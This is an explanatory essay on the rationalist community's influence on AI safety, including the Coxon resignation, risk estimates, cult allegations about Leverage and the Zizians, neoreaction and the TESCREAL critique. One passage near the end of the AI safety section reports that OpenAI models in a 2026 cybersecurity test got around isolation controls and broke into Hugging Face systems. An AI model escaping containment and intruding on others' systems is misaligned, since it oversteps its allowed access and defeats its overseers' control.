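In 2018 the team behind LessWrong opened the Alignment Forum, a more selective site for technical work, first as a trial in July and then fully in October. Posts there also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. To become members of the Forum, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, newcomers must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and a job in the field isn't enough. This keeps the discussion expert but lets existing members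 decide whose work qualifies.

Many prominent safety researchers credited Yudkowsky's essays or his Harry Potter novel with bringing them into the field. He also inspired people who wanted to build the technology. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). Altman said that Yudkowsky had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile personal essay, quotes Altman's posts directly.

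Most of the money for work on AI risk came from effective altruist donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) is the closest academic study of how these parts fit together. It examines web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argues that each helps to sustain the others, as when a student finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company on the community's advice, and then reads and writes research on the same forums. Members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas reach people who have never heard of it.

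This is good evidence of a route for influence, but it doesn't measure how much that route has affected any law or company decision. The study also covers a wider group than the rationalists, united as much by effective altruism and concern for the far future as by rationalism. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* explains that the study appeared in a special issue critical of the AI industry, which also included work by Émile Torres, a prominent opponent of these movements.

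### The same worry from elsewhere

Others had this fear before rationalists did. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines grew more capable, the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the feedback loop that Yudkowsky's case depends on. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

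Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, joined those warning about AI risk in 2023. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes Bengio as an influential spokesperson on existential risk and notes that he became chair of a European Commission working group on its AI code of practice in October 2024.

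Wiener and Good wrote about the risks of AI before Yudkowsky was born. The rationalists' influence on Hinton and Bengio is harder to judge. Both changed their minds about the risks after decades in the field, as language models improved, but by then rationalists had been arguing about them in public for years.

### How journalists told the story

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, "AI doomer" became a common and mostly hostile name for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity. Reporters who looked for the main thinkers behind this view found the rationalists.

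In *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession* (Bloomberg Businessweek, March 2023), Ellen Huet used interviews in and around the community to examine how the belief affects people. She described a group that tries to stay unbiased "even when the conclusions are scary", and argued that a movement which "valorizes extremes" can provide cover for destructive behaviour. Interviews are the right evidence for how people live with a belief, but they can't show whether it is true.

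Cade Metz wrote in the New York Times in August 2025 that the movement had steered hundreds of millions of dollars to companies, laboratories and think tanks, and that it had influenced the OpenAI board's removal of Altman in November 2023. Published grants support the first claim, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Two of the four directors who voted Altman out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruist organisations. But the board said it removed him because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and Toner later gave examples of things he had not told the directors. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision. Altman returned within five days. The two directors' ties make some influence plausible, but they are ties to effective altruism, and the public record doesn't show that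 arguments from LessWrong decided the vote.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience. The book argues that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and it calls for an international agreement to stop its development. Martin Kaste covered it for NPR under a headline about "doomers". He had reported on MIRI in 2011, when it worked out of four apartments in Berkeley. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, who is close to the community, wrote one of the more searching reviews. She objected that the argument relies on a sudden jump in capability, an assumption the book hardly defends. Hanson had raised much the same objection in 2008.

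### The Coxon resignation

The warning reached a far larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press story published by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

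Coxon's former colleagues didn't contradict him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building.

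Some people suspected that Coxon's resignation was a publicity stunt. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gained nothing by raising the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would have to. His resignation is therefore strong evidence that he was sincere, but it does little to show wrongdoing inside the company.

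Others saw the posts as a campaign. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called it a "psy op". Musk was responding to Parker Thayer, a researcher who had found that accounts he described as "AI doomers" spread the posts in the first minutes. Thayer also noted that Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, who both fund AI safety groups, are investors in Anthropic.

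Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was once director of research at Yudkowsky's institute, argues in a personal commentary, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), that Coxon was an effective altruist before he trained a large model. He cites Coxon's 2021 fellowship at a London college that reportedly took effective altruist grants, and a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Moskovitz's foundation, though he calls the exact figure "online gossip at this point". If Goertzel is right, Coxon was not an unconcerned programmer whose work turned him into a critic. But that doesn't show that anyone staged the reaction, and neither the fellowship nor the scholarship makes Coxon a rationalist.

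In another personal essay, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan writes that the loudest warnings about AI come from the rationalists, a single 25-year-old internet subculture whose alumni staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that fund them. A Chinese version on the site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), spread the account further, although its translator changed Coxon's "by the end of the decade" to the end of the century.

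### Does it matter who started it?

Gyges dismisses the field because of these origins, arguing that its centre is disreputable and so "these people shouldn't make policy." This fails as an argument about whether AI is dangerous. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in a very dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists suspected him of bringing Genesis into astronomy. Astronomers settled the question through observation. The claims about AI should also be judged on the evidence, and Wiener and Good made some of them before LessWrong existed.

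A sceptic can examine the claims one at a time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, set them out for this purpose in 2021. He split the argument into six claims and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The first figure, for example, was his estimate of how likely it was that people could build powerful planning systems by 2070, and the third was his estimate of how likely it was that making such systems safe would be much harder than making ones that merely seemed useful. He arrived at about a 5% chance of catastrophe, which he later raised to more than 10%. Reviewers filled in their own numbers. Soares got more than 77%, and the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of this line of thought, got 0.00002%. Duncan reports that Raymond Arnold, who started the Secular Solstice, put the chance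 of an AI catastrophe above 50% in 2025. Hanson remains unconvinced by Yudkowsky's scenario. So a member of the community probably has an estimate of the risk, but it could be high or low.

Where experts got their views matters when someone counts the experts instead of examining their reasons. Suppose a researcher is twice as likely to warn of danger if it is real as if it isn't. Ten researchers who reached that view separately would multiply the odds of danger by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten were repeating one essay they trusted, their warnings would only double the odds. Safety researchers fall somewhere between these cases, and people who share friends and funders are closer to the second than you would guess from their number.

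These ties also matter for work that outsiders can't easily check, such as tests of unreleased models. Transformer gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and has hired from both the AI companies and effective altruist funders. METR began inside a research centre. The centre's founder used to work at OpenAI, went on to lead safety at a US government AI centre, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. The sources who spoke to Transformer thought people generally handled such conflicts in good faith. But friends can share a blind spot without being dishonest. In 2025 a group of researchers compared studies of scheming by AI systems to the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did.

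Academic peer review is the usual remedy, but it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Duncan proposes that assessors declare their conflicts of interest, outsiders repeat their results and independent bodies oversee them. These proposals are reasonable whether the risk is 0.00002% or 77%, and whatever one thinks of rationalists.

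People outside the community can already examine some of the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits says that such cases have generally been security incidents and that better security practice may be a more achievable first step. He also says that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

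Rationalists who agree that the danger is serious still disagree about whether to work for the companies creating it. MIRI wants AI development to stop. Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, stays because he believes the company "is trying its best". Stanciuc writes that such people keep their jobs because they think that if careful people stop, whoever worries least will take the lead. Coxon had heard this argument but left the industry because he thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone else should do about the danger.

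## How well founded are the charges of cultishness, far-right ties and a shared eugenic ideology?

### Is the community a cult?

People who call the rationalists cultish may mean that the whole community is a cult, or that it keeps producing small groups that mistreat their members. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, comes close to the first view. In a 2025 New York Times article by Cade Metz, he compared the movement to cultish and fundamentalist religions, which he said get people to ignore common sense about present problems and look to a fantastical future.

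Epstein's comparison has some basis. Rationalists have founding texts, a private vocabulary, a midwinter ritual and a widespread belief that the world may end soon. But he assumes that the danger is fantastical. If AI might kill everyone, thinking about it is common sense, so his comparison depends on how dangerous AI is, which rationalists and their critics dispute.

Judged by how much it controls its members, which is a better test, the community as a whole does not look like a cult. Cults usually demand obedience to a leader, cut members off from outsiders and make it hard to leave. Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, reports that Yudkowsky has stayed out of community-building, discourages social isolation and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Postrationalists have left and criticise the community openly.

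The second claim has much better support, most of it from the same investigation, which Asterisk published in August 2025. Brennan is a rationalist and interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups, some of them friends or former partners. These ties gave Brennan unusual access but also made the investigation less detached. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some did no evident harm, but Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians did.

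Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers practised "belief reporting", in which a person resolves to tell the truth and then says what they "really" believe. Someone briefly irritated with their partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. Some researchers came to think that mental processes could spread from person to person through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor, but rival factions eventually fought each other with occult rituals. Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame.

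Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, did have a dominant leader. According to Brennan, when a follower objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader would ask several others what they thought, then send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

Brennan traces these failures partly to an implied promise in the Sequences that a better way of thinking will fix your life and let you help save humanity. That promise appeals most to people with serious problems, who often lack the money or friends to leave a bad group. Rationalists also admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing your goals even by unusual means. Someone who runs their life by a new theory of the mind lacks the protection of conventions tested by other people's trial and error, and is in more danger still if they took the theory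 on trust from a friend.

Comparing groups provides the most useful evidence. At Leverage, teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while those that examined one another's minds for ten hours at a time did not. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also recruited idealistic young people. Mike Blume arrived there depressed and unemployed, believing that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed to learn programming. He learned it, got a job and recovered. So neither a vulnerable recruit nor a grand cause is enough to ruin a group. What members do all day and whether they see people outside the group seem to matter a great deal.

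Ten interviews can't show how common such groups are. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". Half a dozen groups seems a lot for a community of a few thousand, but nobody has counted the abusive groups among a similar number of churchgoers or start-up employees.

### The Zizians

Outsiders named the Zizians after Ziz LaSota, who moved to the Bay Area to join the rationalists and effective altruists. She came to believe that CFAR and MIRI discriminated against trans women, misused donations and ignored animal welfare. Her theory that the two halves of a brain can have different values and genders alarmed CFAR's staff, who stopped inviting her to events. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and several associates at a protest against a CFAR event. The group had been in open conflict with the community's institutions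 for about three years before the first of the deaths that made it notorious.

| Date and place | Who died | Murder charges |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, a member of the group | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Rita and Richard Zajko, a member's parents | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko |
| January 2025, California | Curtis Lind, the group's former landlord | Maximilian Snyder |
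| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a border agent, and Bauckholt, a member of the group | Teresa Youngblut, over Maland's death |

News reports usually count all six deaths, including those of two group members whom other people shot. Lind shot Borhanian during an alleged attack on him, and a border agent shot Bauckholt. Federal prosecutors, who have linked the group to four murders, leave these two out. But California prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with murdering Borhanian, on the theory that they were responsible for her death even though Lind fired the gun (Courthouse News, 2025).

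By mid-November 2026, no one had been convicted of these killings. Early that year, seven members were in jail in three states awaiting trial (WHYY, *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, 2026). Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June. She denies any part in her parents' deaths and has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself (ABC News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026). Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty. Dao and Leatham are due to go on trial in January 2027.

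Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers dispute the official account of the Vermont shooting (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). At a September hearing, the first in more than a year, the judge complained about the slow exchange of evidence (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

The authorities describe LaSota as the group's leader, but the charges against her in June concerned guns, drugs and trespassing, not murder. Her lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she will represent herself in the federal gun case.

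Brennan thinks the violence came from the group's version of decision theory, which held that you should always escalate when threatened. It starts from a respectable idea. Suppose a blackmailer gains G if the victim pays and loses C if the victim refuses and the blackmailer has to carry out the threat. If the victim pays with probability p, the threat is worth making only when

p × G > (1 − p) × C

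A sensible blackmailer leaves alone a victim who is known never to pay. But this works only if the other side knows about the policy in advance. A police officer who stops a car doesn't know that the driver has resolved never to back down, so the resolution doesn't deter the officer and makes a shooting more likely.

Brennan points out that members had argued for their theory for years, and that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If so, a leader's control would not explain what he allegedly did. But Snyder has not been tried. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) reports that prosecutors allege he lay in wait for Lind and killed him to stop him testifying, whereas Courthouse News states as fact that he did it. Brennan also writes as though the group's guilt were settled, while admitting that any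 account of its inner workings is speculative. It is fair to call the Zizians an offshoot of the rationalist community, since it supplied LaSota with much of her vocabulary and many of her early contacts, but it is unfair to attribute their rule about escalation to rationalists generally.

### Neoreaction

Neoreaction is an anti-democratic, anti-egalitarian online movement associated with the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wants a single executive to run the state like a company. Some of its early links with the rationalists are documented. Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias under the name Mencius Moldbug and debated Robin Hanson in 2010. Michael Anissimov, once the media director of Yudkowsky's institute, became an open neoreactionary and wrote for a blog called More Right, a play on LessWrong's name.

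RationalWiki, a volunteer-run site that attacks pseudoscience, argues that LessWrong gave neoreactionaries an audience and a style of argument. The site also helped make Roko's basilisk famous. This was a 2010 suggestion by a LessWrong user called Roko that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for years, which drew far more attention to it. He later said he had never thought the argument sound.

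The critic Elizabeth Sandifer took the title of her book *Neoreaction a Basilisk* from the episode. She reads Yudkowsky alongside Yarvin and Nick Land, the philosopher who called neoreaction the "Dark Enlightenment". She argues that all three men trust their own reasoning to rebuild the world from first principles, and that each is led to something monstrous, but she doesn't claim that Yudkowsky belongs to the movement. Her reading of how they think is interesting and fits what happened at Leverage rather well. But a resemblance between three writers doesn't show that one led readers to another, or that their readers share any politics.

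Gideon Lewis-Kraus made a more practical criticism in a 2020 New Yorker article about Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, where commenters could defend ideas that most publications would refuse to print, including claims about race and intelligence. He took the commitment to open argument seriously, but thought that rationalists often neglected power and history, and that people who have never suffered discrimination find it easier to treat such questions as a game. An open forum can also help a fringe movement, even if the host completely disagrees with it, by giving it readers and making it seem worth arguing with.

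Both sides can cite Alexander's record. In 2013 he published a long explanation of neoreactionary thought, which he made as persuasive as he could. Later that year he published *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, an even longer rebuttal that used figures on crime, war and the stability of monarchies to dispute the claim that modern democracy has made life worse. His critics see the first essay as an advertisement for the movement. His defenders can reply that the second is among the most thorough refutations of neoreaction, and that he could hardly have refuted it without understanding it.

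Yudkowsky has been blunter in rejecting neoreaction. When TechCrunch associated LessWrong with the movement in 2013, he replied that the site had never endorsed or linked to the neoreactionary blog More Right and had always supported the Enlightenment. He has rejected the movement again since.

Surveys suggest that few members are neoreactionaries. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 28 of 3,060 respondents (0.9%) chose that label, down from around 2% in earlier surveys. In the 2024 survey of readers of Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, about 35% called themselves liberal, 30% social democratic and 20% libertarian, which leaves about 15% for all other positions, including conservative. These surveys are voluntary, and many of the blog's readers are not rationalists, but the results would have to be extremely inaccurate for a far-right majority to exist.

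The surveys don't refute RationalWiki's claim, however, because a forum can matter a good deal to a small movement even if few of the forum's users belong to it. The surveys measured the share of rationalists who were neoreactionaries, not the share of neoreactionaries who came through rationalist sites. If neoreaction had 300 committed followers in 2016, 28 people would be less than 1% of LessWrong's respondents but more than 9% of the movement.

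People also disagree about how much of this history belongs in an encyclopedia. In 2024 the blogger Tracing Woodgrains accused David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator and prominent RationalWiki contributor, of using his position to make Wikipedia's coverage of LessWrong more hostile. The essay described how Gerard had emphasised the basilisk and neoreaction and had pressed to exclude sources he considered unreliable. It also reported that Wikipedia's editors had barred him in 2021 from editing about Alexander. In Gerard's defence, Wikipedia's rules do favour press coverage over a community's account of itself, and the press had covered both subjects. But reporters who consult Wikipedia may repeat its emphasis in articles that Wikipedia then cites, so several articles making the same charge may all rely on one source. The evidence of Yarvin's comments and Anissimov's job doesn't depend on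 Gerard, and anyone can still check it.

Whom to invite is still in dispute. In June 2024 the Guardian reported that Manifest, a conference on prediction markets held at Lighthaven, had included speakers who had promoted eugenics or scientific racism. Forecasters rented the campus for the event, and some attendees objected to the guest list. The episode doesn't mean the audience were neoreactionaries, but it shows why citing surveys of members' opinions has not satisfied critics. They object to the people the community is willing to associate with, and the surveys provide little information about that.

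### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The paper groups rationalism with six other outlooks. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The other two are effective altruism and longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

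Gebru and Torres group the movements on both historical and philosophical grounds. They say the movements grew out of one another, share members and donors, and look forward to a technological utopia. The case for including the "R" rests largely on Yudkowsky, who took part in Extropian discussions in the 1990s and was a singularitarian before he wrote about rationality. The community he founded treats better reasoning as a way to bring about a good future with AI.

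The argument about eugenics starts with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who hoped to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics, arguing that it kept the aim of a better human stock but replaced selective breeding with genetic engineering and machines. They add that old prejudices survived, for example in the habit of ranking people by IQ, and now influence the race to build artificial general intelligence.

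Huxley is good evidence about transhumanism, but the link to rationalism is weaker. Bayes' theorem implies nothing about who should have children. Intellectual descent alone proves little in any case. Karl Pearson, who gave statistics its standard measure of correlation, held a chair of eugenics, and statisticians of all views still use that measure. The claim that eugenic attitudes survive is stronger because it concerns people alive now. Some rationalists write favourably about choosing embryos for health or intelligence. They generally answer that parents would be choosing freely, whereas the old eugenicists sterilised people by force. That is an enormous moral difference, but critics can still object that millions of free choices might express the same view about whose lives are worth having.

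*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's reply to Torres, accepts that the term points to something real. Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology, and that our descendants can and should spread through space. Outsiders who don't know this will find their argument hard to follow. But Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development, while Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives AI could have saved. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who have different programmes even though they share a belief in elections and free speech that would astonish a medieval peasant.

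Torres had already offered an answer in a 2023 Truthdig essay on the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Torres described their quarrel with the doomers as a family dispute, in which both sides want the same cosmic future but disagree about how risky it is to get there. Andreessen has called himself a "TESCREAList" on his social media profile. The point is fair as a description of long-term hopes, but the label is much less useful for predicting what someone wants governments to do. Brennan notes that Torres would support a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On that question, Torres is far closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is.

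Torres also argues that the bundle is dangerous because its members might sacrifice living people for a vast imagined future. One example is Yudkowsky's claim that it would be better to torture one person than to let an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these. The large effective altruist funders support work for both living people and future generations. Brennan thinks even the quarrel over climate change is mostly about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord, a longtermist, puts the chance that climate change will end humanity at about one in a thousand. Anyone who gave great weight to future generations and saw no larger threat would want drastic action on it. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely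 to kill everyone.

Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on philosophical conclusions outside the classroom, and that the danger comes from doing so. The later investigation of abusive groups supports this on a small scale, since Leverage's researchers and the Zizians reorganised their lives around abstract theories. Torres's worry therefore has some support, but from a few isolated groups rather than the donors and companies Torres mainly has in mind.

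By 2025 the idea had reached books for general readers. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* both treat people who promise paradise from AI and people who fear extinction from it as having much the same outlook. In 2026 "TESCREAL" is still mainly a critics' term, and few of the people it covers apply it to themselves except as a joke.
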